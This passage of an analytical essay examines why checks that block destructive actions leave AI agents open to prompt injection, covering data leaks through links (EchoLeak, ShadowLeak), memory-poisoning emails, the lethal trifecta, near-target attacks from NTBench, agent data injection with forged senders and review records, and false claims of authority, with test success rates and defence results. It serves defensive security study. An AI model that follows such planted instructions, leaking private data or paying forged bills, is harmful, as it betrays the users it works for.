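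Developers could widen the definition of what to stop. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code's reviewer already go well beyond deletion, and a developer could go further and write "stop anything that harms the user". In theory, F would then contain all of H, and no harmful action would be missed.

But the check still has to detect those actions. It would need information about which input led to a call and where that input came from. Siu and colleagues represent this information as idealised functions, called oracles, because a real system has to infer it from a neural network's behaviour and may never do so perfectly. Other facts don't exist yet when the check runs. If the assistant gives an outsider access to an empty folder, the harm may come a month later, when the user moves the salary list into it.

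Widening the definition defeats the argument if the new definition covers every action in R ∩ H, the check can apply it with the facts it has, and false alarms stay rare enough that people leave the check on. This may be realistic for an agent with a narrow job, but it seems much less so for one that can run any command on a programmer's machine.

An attacker can look for whatever actions the check leaves open, whereas accidents happen in proportions that depend on the agent's work and its typical mistakes. But the attacker's choice is limited. Someone who hides text on a public web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it, which tools they have or what their users asked for. OpenAI's GPT-Red could practice its attacks on a copy of the vending machine, which few outside attackers could do.

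A stronger objection is that an attacker can choose an action but be unable to induce it. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is good evidence that r(a) can be low, but the attackers had optimised their texts against an earlier model. Also, if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes in 720 about one time in eighteen. Many agents also run on cheaper models, which attempted unauthorised actions about three times as often as the leading models in a comparison by Mellafe Zuvic.

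How low an attack's success rate must be depends on the number of attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly n × p when that product is small. To keep the risk from a thousand emails below 1%, p has to be below about 0.001%. The argument fails in practice when the agent is robust enough that an attacker can't make enough attempts to raise n × p to a worrying level.

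Whether a gap exists depends on the agent's permissions, and a developer can make premise 4 false by cutting them. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Customers will lie to her and sometimes threaten her, so her employer caps refunds in software rather than relying on her judgement alone. David C reports a more general rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads something from an outsider drops to that outsider's privileges.

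This is the most decisive of the four objections because it holds even if the model is easy to fool and the check is poor, as long as every action still open to an influenced agent is either harmless or stopped. Meeting that condition would make the office assistant less useful. Under Willison and Bista's rule, the assistant couldn't look up the contract after reading the supplier's request, because the supplier has no access to the user's files.

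### Why one gap can be enough

Another invented example is a larger office assistant that can take twelve kinds of harmful action. Its developer studied its past mistakes and built a check that stops eight of these kinds, such as deleting files, emptying mailboxes and overwriting documents. These eight account for 98% of the harm the assistant would do by accident. The other four are opening a link that gives away private data, changing the account on a payment, sharing a folder with an outsider and forwarding mail to an outsider.

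The developer can fairly call this a good check. An attacker, however, only needs one of the four remaining kinds. Suppose that each email he sends has a 5% chance of leading the assistant to do what he wants, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that twenty emails all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Now the developer adds three of the four remaining kinds of action to the check. Accidental harm falls a little further. If the last kind is as easy to induce as the others, the attacker aims all twenty emails at it and still has a 64% chance of success. If it is harder to induce, and each email has only a 1% chance of working, his overall chance drops to about 18% because the extra rules stop the easier actions.

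The difference comes from adding up in one case and picking the best in the other. Write m(a) for how often the agent takes action a by mistake and h(a) for the harm it does. The accidental harm that the check misses is

the sum of m(a) × h(a) over all actions in H \ F.

Every action the developer adds to F takes its share out of this sum. For the attacker, write g(a) for what an action is worth to him. His best expected gain from one attempt is

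the largest value of r(a) × g(a) among the actions in (R ∩ H) \ F.

This value falls only when the developer blocks the attacker's best action, and then only to the value of the next-best one. An action the agent almost never takes by mistake adds almost nothing to the sum, so a developer who works from accident logs has little reason to add it to the safety check, even though it can be the attacker's best choice.

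Like the earlier estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 64% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the email always works on one assistant in twenty, because of how its owner set it up, and never works on the rest. Sending twenty emails to the same assistant then gives the attacker only a 5% chance of success. Sending one email to each of twenty unrelated users would still give him a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed and revise his text may do better than any of these figures.

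### What people have planted on the web

The two sets overlap because attackers sometimes ask for destructive actions. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases, and added material from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 157 were meant to make the AI reading them run a damaging command, such as deleting all files or dropping database tables. Only 13 were meant to extract information such as a system prompt or a secret.

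Most of the collection had little to do with either. More than half of the instructions were meant to make a model produce garbage, such as random numbers, and about 4,000 were meant to keep personal or copyrighted material from being reused. In the main crawl, about 80% came from the sites' own operators, many of whom seem to have wanted to annoy or repel automated readers. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would comply with the instructions while summarising a page. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, but the test didn't measure how often an agent would run a destructive command.

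In the Common Crawl study, Google also found several sites with instructions that would delete all files on a user's machine, and only a few attempts to steal data. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One would have deleted what looks like a backup folder. Others were meant to obtain a secret key, a donation through a payment link, or a poem about corn. Another specified a $5,000 PayPal payment down to the confirmation step. Sewani takes that detail as a sign that somebody meant it to be used, but doesn't report that any agent paid.

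A check on deletions would help against the deletion requests, as long as the agent or its user recognised what the command would do. But these counts probably overstate how much of the problem such a check covers. All three searches looked for familiar phrases, such as instructions to ignore everything that came before, and would tend to miss an injection that reads like ordinary office mail. The people who write crude injections may also have little to gain from success. OpenAI sees a different mix in attacks developed specifically against ChatGPT, which most often try to make it send private information from a conversation to someone else.

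## Harm without destruction: disclosure, added access and sequences of steps

The office assistant can send private information to an outsider by opening a link, as well as by using its mail tool. To fetch a page, a program sends the server the page's full address, and part of that address can be free text, such as the words someone types into a search engine. Whoever runs the server can read every address requested. If a stranger's email leads the assistant to request a page from the stranger's server with a client's name in the address, the stranger learns the name, whatever page comes back.

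### Disclosure through reads and links

A destructive-action check tests for damage on the user's side, and opening a link causes none. Her files, messages and settings don't change, so a developer could honestly give the tool MCP's read-only hint. To detect the harm, the check would need information about where the text in the address came from and who runs the server that receives it.

Links are only one of the ways a tool could pass on stolen data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls these ways "almost limitless", and his examples include loading an image and showing the user a link to click. Permission to read is just as hard to classify, because an agent can use the same access to a mailbox to summarise meeting notes or to pick out password-reset links (*SoK*, 2025).

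Backups don't help with these harms. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* gives the example of an agent that reviews a stranger's code change, where a planted comment contains an instruction to upload the programmer's private key. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the project doesn't take the key back. The programmer can at least replace the key, which isn't an option when the leaked information is a salary, a diagnosis or the terms of a contract.

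The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. An attacker with no account at the company and no way to question Copilot only had to send an employee one email. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it could retrieve that email along with internal material, and private data then went to the attacker's server without her clicking anything. She would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

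Copilot couldn't send email on its own, and the attack didn't delete or change any documents, so a rule about asking before deletions would not have applied. Microsoft had defenses meant to stop planted instructions and outgoing data, but the Aim Security researchers who found the flaw got past all of them.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and published an advisory on June 11. Reddy and Gujral add that the patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings, which makes Copilot safer but less useful. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence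 that such an attack could work against a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, and nobody is known to have lost data to it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as concrete, since Willison lists similar findings against ChatGPT and other products going back to April 2023. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data had taken.

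Blocking one route for leaking data leaves others open. In 2025, researchers used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research mode pass on data from a connected Gmail inbox. The request came from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after it was reported, and again there was no sign of real victims. Microsoft has also fixed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

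### Access that an attacker can use later

Sharing a folder or inviting a collaborator only adds a permission, so it isn't destructive by MCP's definition. The user can usually undo it with one click.

Removing an outsider's access, like changing a leaked password, doesn't undo what he did while he had it. Say the assistant shares the contracts folder with a stranger on Monday and the user removes him on Friday. The sharing list is back to what it was, but the stranger may have copied every document. A check based only on how easily the user can undo an action would miss this.

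The user also has to notice that an outsider has access before she can remove him. People discover that a folder is missing when they next need it, but an extra name on a sharing list doesn't interrupt their work. If three new documents go into the folder each working day and the user reviews her sharing list once a quarter, an outsider added at a random time will have access to about a hundred new documents, on average, before she removes him.

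Weakening a security setting can cause harm later. An assistant with access to account settings might turn off the warning about logins from new devices. The user loses nothing that day, but if an attacker gets her password a month later, he can log in without setting off the warning.

Many assistants also have a memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over between conversations. A false note can influence the assistant's answers for months, even though adding a note looks harmless and may be something the user wants.

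Microsoft (2026) documented companies planting such notes for advertising. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to change an assistant's memory. The companies hid them behind links and buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Someone who clicked would get a summary, but the prompt also instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

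The click puts these prompts into the chat window as if the user had typed them, unlike the text in the stranger's email. An assistant that trusts its user more than it trusts web pages will therefore treat them as her requests. Microsoft says text planted in emails and documents can have the same effect.

The harm comes later, and often somewhere else. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog and forgets about it. Weeks later he asks his AI assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and his company commits millions to the one the button promoted. The favoured website may also have a comment section, and an assistant that treats the site as reliable may give extra weight to comments from strangers.

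Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't say how many succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Most assistants let users view their saved memories and delete false ones, but a user who doesn't suspect anything has little reason to look.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether a single email could plant a false note in the memory of a personal agent that reads mail. An attempt succeeded only if the agent stored the note, kept it out of its reply to the user and acted on it in a later session. Across 56 test cases, attempts succeeded 87.5% of the time against an agent called OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against one built on Anthropic's Claude Code software running Sonnet 4.6.

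Neither percentage is a general rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to write these emails, using a stand-in for the target agents, so a less prepared attacker would probably do worse. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that the success of memory attacks varies substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals.

Memory also lets planted text cause harm in a later session. In the first session, a check has only an innocent-looking note to judge. By the time the agent acts on the note, the email that planted it may no longer be in the model's context, and the false note looks like something the user once told the agent. Some agents also check mail on a schedule while the user is away, so the user may not see the agent add the note.

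### The lethal trifecta

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a "lethal trifecta" of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to find private data and send it to him. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not every attack. For example, a stranger who wants the agent to pay him doesn't need private data.

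The office assistant's tools divide up like this.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | yes | yes | no |
| Search files | yes | yes, if a file came from outside | no |
| Open link | no | yes | yes |
| Send mail | no | no | yes |
| Schedule payment | no | no | hardly |
| Share folder | yes, the folder's contents | no | yes |
| Delete file | no | no | no |

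No tool has all three capabilities, so a developer who reviews the tools separately may approve every one. But seven of the 21 possible pairs of tools have all three between them, including the tools for reading mail and opening links.

The risk therefore depends on the whole session, meaning everything the agent can reach and has read while working on a task. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, according to Model Context Protocol, and a server's developer can't know what else they will install. In one demonstration, researchers attacked an agent with a planted calendar event. The agent's tool for reading the calendar was dangerous because the agent also had a tool for running code.

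The risk also changes during a session. Before the office assistant has read anything, opening a link can't reveal much. After it has read the user's mail and a stranger's instructions, opening a link can reveal a secret.

Now suppose the stranger wants the terms of a contract. The table follows a successful attack, with a check that judges every call separately.

| Step | What the assistant does | What the check can tell | Verdict | Result |
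|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the new messages | it changes nothing | allow | private mail and the stranger's text are in the session |
| 2 | searches the files for the contract | it changes nothing | allow | the contract's terms are in the session too |
| 3 | opens a link to the stranger's site, with some of the terms in the address | it changes nothing | allow | the stranger has the terms |
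| 4 | tells the user it has dealt with her mail | there is no tool call to check | none | the user has no reason to suspect anything |

Each time, the check correctly finds that the call changes nothing. To detect the leak at step 3, it would need a record that the stranger's text came in at step 1 and that the terms came from a private file at step 2. Taint tracking, described in a later section, keeps this kind of record. Several draft proposals for new MCP labels would also help a client detect when a session has all three capabilities.

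Even a history of the session isn't enough to determine whether the step is harmful. Sending the supplier the signed contract takes the same sequence of steps, so a rule that blocked the sequence would also block that useful task.

A check on deletions can also come too late. Willison gives the example of an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. If the assistant asks before deleting, the user may discover the attack, but the assistant has already forwarded the messages. An attacker who knows about the check can leave out the deletion.

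### Predicting where permitted steps can lead

Ideally, a developer could find out in advance whether any sequence of permitted steps ends in a leak. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied a version of this problem for operating system permissions.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as reading or owning it. A command that changes the table first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or remove rights and create or destroy subjects and objects.

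Many document-sharing services, for example, let every editor of a document invite more editors. As a command, that rule is

if x can edit document d, then let y edit document d.

The user invites a colleague, the colleague invites a contractor, and the contractor invites someone the user has never heard of. Each invitation follows the rule. Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right when it puts that right into a table cell that didn't have it. They call a starting table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

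A leak in this sense needn't be harmful, because people want to share things. The researchers therefore suggest removing the subjects that the owner trusts from the table, and then asking whether the right can still spread. The office assistant should stay in the table even though the user trusts it, because a stranger's email may steer it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof shows how to make a permission table imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state, and each command makes one move. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

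In this construction, a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no procedure can always predict leaks. This is true even within some fixed sets of commands, because a single Turing machine can imitate all the others.

With some restrictions on the commands, a procedure does exist. The table combines results from the 1976 paper and Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

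| Restriction on the commands | Can a procedure always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| each command performs only one operation | yes |
| no command creates a subject or an object | yes, but it may take impractically long |
| nothing is ever removed, and each command tests at most one right | yes |
| nothing is ever removed, but a command may test two rights | no |

When each command performs only one operation, the shortest leaking sequence can only be so long, so a procedure can try every sequence up to that length. Harrison and colleagues admit that this case isn't very realistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

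If no command can create subjects or objects, the number of possible tables is finite but can be enormous. Ten subjects, twenty objects and three rights allow 2^600 tables, or about 4 × 10^180. A procedure may not have to examine them all, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the table.

The take-grant model, a more specialised design, is much easier to analyse. Subjects can pass on rights only under a few fixed rules. For example, a subject with a "take" right over another can take rights from it. A procedure can decide whether a right can spread, and its running time is proportional to the size of the system.

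The theorem by Harrison and colleagues rules out a general procedure that certifies every possible system. Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe, and they didn't want the theorem to discourage people who verify operating systems. The office assistant, for example, has seven fixed tools, so its developer could probably list every way access might spread. A general procedure would have been useful for users who keep assembling new combinations of tools.

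The theorem is about who can obtain a right, but data can leak without anyone obtaining one. In the attack on the contract, the stranger never gained permission to read the user's files. The assistant had permission and gave him the contents. A system can therefore pass this test and still have the problem Willison describes.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) make a similar argument about agents that can run programs. They describe an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no procedure can do that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, a procedure exists, but the problem is again PSPACE-complete. They also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together.

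A developer can measure how often attacks succeed in tests, or limit the agent to a few fixed tools so that it can't run arbitrary programs. *SoK* therefore goes too far when it concludes from a similar argument that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

### Widening the definition of "destructive"

A developer could respond by broadening the definition of "destructive" to include any action that sends information out, gives someone access, spends money or weakens a setting. The assistant would then have to ask before each of these actions.

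Take an ordinary morning with twelve messages and no attack, and suppose the assistant needs twenty calls to deal with them.

| Type of call | Number of calls | Questions under the deletion rule | Questions under the wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the new mail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search files | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Open links in messages | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Send replies | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Schedule payments | 2 | 0 | 2 |
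| Share a folder with a new colleague | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete a temporary file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 1 | 15 |

The user now has to answer fifteen questions about twelve messages. A very cautious developer would also make the agent ask before the five calls that read mail or files, because those calls bring private data into the session, and then every call would need approval.

Over 200 working mornings, the wider rule leads to 3,000 questions. If planted emails lead to two harmful calls in that time, one question in 1,500 is about an attack. Even that question may be hard to answer, because the user would have to read a long web address and recognise some of the contract's terms in it to spot the leak. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

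The wider rule is more practical for agents that rarely deal with outsiders. UT Austin recommends that a programming agent read and edit files inside its project freely, but always ask before it publishes or deploys code. The agent may edit a hundred files before it publishes anything, so the programmer gets few questions. An office assistant would have to ask more often, because much of its work is answering outsiders, opening their links and paying their bills.

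The developer could reduce the number of questions by exempting routine cases, such as replies to people who wrote first, links to websites the user already visits, and payments to existing payees. If these exemptions cover all five replies, four of the links and both payments, only four questions remain, which most users could tolerate. But the stranger also wrote first, so the assistant could send him the contract in a reply without asking. A payment to the supplier would also count as routine even if the stranger's email had changed the account number, unless the check compared that number with the supplier's real one.

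## Correct-looking actions based on altered details or false facts

A rule that blocks whole kinds of action must still allow the ones the user asks for. If the user wants a bill paid, the assistant must be able to pay it. An attacker can then change a detail of the permitted action, such as the amount, the date or the account. The attacker can also give the assistant false information, so that it makes a decision that would be right if the information were true.

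### Altered details

Many tests of AI agents use an attack goal unrelated to the user's task. One is AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. For example, the user might ask for a recurring payment while the attacker plants text with an instruction to change the user's password. A model that rejects anything irrelevant to the request will do well on such a test but may still accept a small change to the payment.

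Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, built a benchmark called NTBench to look for this weakness. They start from a correct outcome of the task, y, and suppose that d(a, y) measures how much another outcome, a, differs from it. The near targets are then

{a : d(a, y) ≤ ε} ∩ {a : a is incorrect or harmful},

where ε is the largest difference that still counts as near. A paraphrase of the correct answer is close to it but isn't a near target, because nothing is wrong with it. Changing the password is wrong, but it is too far from the payment to qualify. In practice, Gong and colleagues never set a value for ε. They had a language model propose the smallest changes that would make a correct outcome wrong or harmful, together with a planted instruction asking for each one.

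| | Payment task | Code repository task |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | a recurring payment of the amount she usually pays for Spotify | a star (a public bookmark) for any of her repositories that has none |
| Correct action | schedule 50 for April 1 | star the repository on linear algebra |
| Fixed target, unrelated to the task | change her password | invite a stranger as a collaborator |
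| Incorrect near target | schedule 50 for April 2 | star a different repository |
| Harmful near target | schedule 51 for April 1 | delete the repository she wanted to star |

A destructive-action check would stop the deletion in the last row, but a payment of 51 would not trigger it. The examples also show that an incorrect action can be hard to distinguish from a harmful one. Paying rent a day late may cost more than overpaying by one dollar, and Gong and colleagues allow a target to count as both incorrect and harmful.

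They tested seven models, including Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Each model faced three attempts per case, where a case is one point in a task at which the agent reads outside text. Each attempt planted a single instruction, the same for every model, without a ready-made attack template around it. An attempt counted only if the model didn't make the same mistake without the planted text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt worked, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are useful to the user.

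| Model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful | AgentDyn: fixed | AgentDyn: incorrect | AgentDyn: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 17.2 |
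| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

Every model did worse on both kinds of near target than on fixed targets. Some of the gaps are small, such as the difference between 1.5% and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5. The AgentDojo figures move in steps of about 0.7 points, which implies roughly 140 cases per model, so that difference is about two cases against four. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from 2.3% to 32.4% is too large to be chance. Even a single attempt at an incorrect target worked on that model 13.7% of the time.

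Different success checks may explain part of it. For a near target, the agent only had to call the right tool with the right details. For a fixed target, the benchmark's own check required the resulting change in the simulated environment, which is harder to achieve if the goal takes several calls. Gong and colleagues also discarded near targets that a separate model couldn't carry out when told to, which removed some attempts that would have failed. They don't claim that near targets make it easier for an attacker to reach a goal he has already chosen.

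Three experts audited 600 of the targets. For the agent tasks, a majority judged 98% of the sampled incorrect targets to be errors and 92% of the sampled harmful targets to be harmful, so mislabelled targets can't explain much of the result.

The agents ran without filters, automated reviewers or any other added defence, and the models used little or no reasoning before they acted. A finished product might have such defences and use a model that reasons more. But nobody adapted these instructions to the model under attack, as a determined attacker would.

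An attack's value depends on what the attacker gains as well as how often it succeeds. An attacker gains nothing from most wrong dates. If we use the GPT-5.6 Sol rates purely for illustration, a 5.7% chance of an extra dollar is worth about six cents to an attacker, while a 2.3% chance of a $5,000 transfer is worth $115. Attackers profit mainly from changing the recipient or altering amounts by a lot. NTBench measures these changes only in part, because it alters amounts in small steps and replaces recipients only with others that already appear in the task or in what the agent has read. Its results are therefore better evidence that models accept small changes than that they will send large sums to a stranger.

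### Do models resist what they recognise as harmful?

In both agent benchmarks, every model followed incorrect targets more often than harmful ones. A possible but unproven explanation is that models refuse requests they detect as harmful but don't react to a wrong detail, such as a date. If so, an agent's own caution would protect well against deletions but poorly against subtle errors, and an attacker would do better to request the errors.

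However, in the language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, the harmful targets also tended to be less probable relative to the normal answer than the incorrect ones, and models may have rejected them for that reason alone. Gong and colleagues measured how much less probable each target was than the normal answer, according to a language model. The median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect targets than for the fixed ones, depending on the type of task, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful targets.

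This measurement wasn't taken for the agent tasks, but the design of their targets suggests a similar problem. When the agent's correct next step was only to read something, an incorrect target could be the same step with one detail changed, such as reading the wrong file. A harmful target had to change something in the outside world, so it needed a different tool. A model that prefers to continue with the expected tool would therefore resist more of the harmful targets than the incorrect ones, even without recognising any harm.

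Other results suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. On the language tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed harmful targets about a fifth as often as incorrect ones (4.1% against 19.2%), while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed them about two-thirds as often (32.8% against 51.3%). Both models faced the same targets, so unless they respond very differently to distance, some of the gap probably comes from how strongly each developer trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

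The results for code also fit this reading. On code-completion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 56.6% of the incorrect targets and 49.5% of the harmful ones, but none of the fixed ones. One of the harmful targets switched off a setting that makes a program verify the identity of the servers it connects to. This takes one short line of code that looks like any other setting, so a model could easily write it without detecting the consequence.

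Models probably do resist harm they recognise, but NTBench can't show how much of the difference this explains. A cleaner test would keep the distance constant and vary only the harm, for example by comparing a planted payment of 51 with one of 49.

### False facts

An agent that an attacker gets to pay 51 instead of 50 has still followed an instruction from outside text. Developers have made this less common by training models to distrust such instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack that needs no instruction because the model mistakes planted text for a fact that the system recorded.

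A tool's results usually mix two kinds of data. In an email, for example, the mail program fills in who sent it, and the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call data like the sender field trusted, because an outsider can't normally set it, and data like the body untrusted. Both reach the model as one sequence of text, so the model has to work out where one ends and the other begins.

Write I for the instructions from the developer and user, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and x for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. When an ordinary injection succeeds, the model behaves almost as if x were one of its instructions:

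model(I, T, U + x) ≈ model(I + x, T, U).

When agent data injection succeeds, the model behaves almost as if x were one of its trusted facts:

model(I, T, U + x) ≈ model(I, T + x, U).

Suppose the user tells the office assistant to pay bills only when they come from her supplier's address. The stranger's email contains text that the model misreads as a separate message from that address, with a bill in it. The assistant checks the sender as instructed, finds the supplier's address and pays. Every step after the misreading was correct, but the stranger had forged the address that the user told the assistant to check.

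Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions on real products.

- **Button identities.** A user asks a browser agent to summarise the reviews of a product. A planted review makes the model confuse two buttons, so it means to click "Read More" and clicks "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- **Senders.** A programmer asks a coding agent to apply a fix, but only one that comes from a maintainer, a person responsible for the project. The agent takes a stranger's comment for a maintainer's and runs the stranger's command.
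- **Records of past steps.** A programmer asks a coding agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The model finds what looks like a record of its own review, with harmless code in it, and merges the real change without ever looking at it.

The second and third versions worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents asked the user for approval first, but their requests left out the important detail or cited the forged fact as justification. The attack on buttons failed against ChatGPT Atlas because it gives each button a random label that an outsider can't predict.

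The team also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside any agent, asking questions such as who wrote the first comment in a thread. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases when they read structured records, and in 33% to 100% when they read web pages. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may give the attacker's answer less often.

### Which defences caught the false facts

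In a version of AgentDojo, an agent running GPT-5.2 with no defence beyond the model's own training followed 0.2% of 935 planted instructions but was misled by 49.1% of 108 data injections. Choi and colleagues then added seven defences, one of them at two strengths.

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | the model relies on its training | 49.1% |
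| Input filter | looks for planted instructions before the model reads the text | 50.0% |
| Output reviewer | a second model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning first | the agent fixes its plan before it reads outside text | 40.7% |
| Random labels | adds unpredictable codes to the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| Two models | the model that chooses actions never reads outside text directly | 25.0% |
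| Data tracking, normal | also restricts what outside data may be used for | 23.1% |
| Limits on tool calls | written policies restrict the details of each call | 22.2% |
| Data tracking, strict | also follows the indirect influence of outside data | 0.0% |

The input filter recognised about a third of the planted instructions and none of the data injections, which contain no instructions to detect. The output reviewer let 94 of the 108 attacks through and flagged the other 14 for a person to examine. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, so the person would usually have looked for the wrong problem. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, which sees no tool results, this one received everything the agent had read, including the forged facts, and like the agent it treated them as true.

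Making a plan in advance helped only a little, because the attack can succeed without changing the plan. For example, an agent can follow the plan "Find the supplier's bill and pay it" exactly and still pay a forged bill.

Random labels worked when the agent had to look up one particular field, since the forged version lacked the right code. They failed when the agent processed a whole list. For example, an agent adding up a month's transactions would include the forged one, whatever its label.

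Strict data tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. The weaker setting did worse than it should have because a programming error dropped some of the marks on outside data. The agent completed 81.4% of its tasks with limits on tool calls and 83.3% with random labels.

These percentages come from one model and a fairly small set of attacks, and they depend on the attacker knowing how the agent lays out its data. An attacker can learn this from an open-source agent's code, but it is harder to find out for an agent that runs on a company's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, and that his team had not heard of any fix. No one had publicly reported its use outside research.

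### False claims of authority

An attacker who can't forge a record can claim that someone has approved what he wants. The best-known example is the restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced, which told ChatGPT it had full authority to submit an employee's details. Radware's *ShadowLeak* identifies it as one of the emails behind the Deep Research flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025.

OpenAI says the email worked in 50% of tests, while Radware claims 100% for its final version. They may have tested different variants or at different times. Neither figure measures the effect of claiming authority by itself, which Radware lists as one of six persuasive devices in the email. Others made the destination look official and warned that the report would be incomplete if the agent didn't finish the job. Radware's first, more direct requests had failed, and Radware found it easier to convince the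 model that the task was legitimate than to get it to open a suspicious address.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) isolates the claim better, reporting tests of 45 models with a false statement of authority stored in the agent's memory and worded as a routine notice from an institution. Anthropic's models never acted on the statement in more than 2,400 trials, or on progressively stronger versions in a further 300, although a different attack in the same paper did succeed against them. Some models from other developers did act on false claims.

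The false claim of authority may have added little for some of those models. GPT-4.1-nano broke its rule in 82% of trials without such a claim, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 62%. When no rule prohibited the action, every model carried out a casual request. An attacker therefore needs to claim authority mainly when a rule prohibits the action, and the office assistant has a rule only about deletion.

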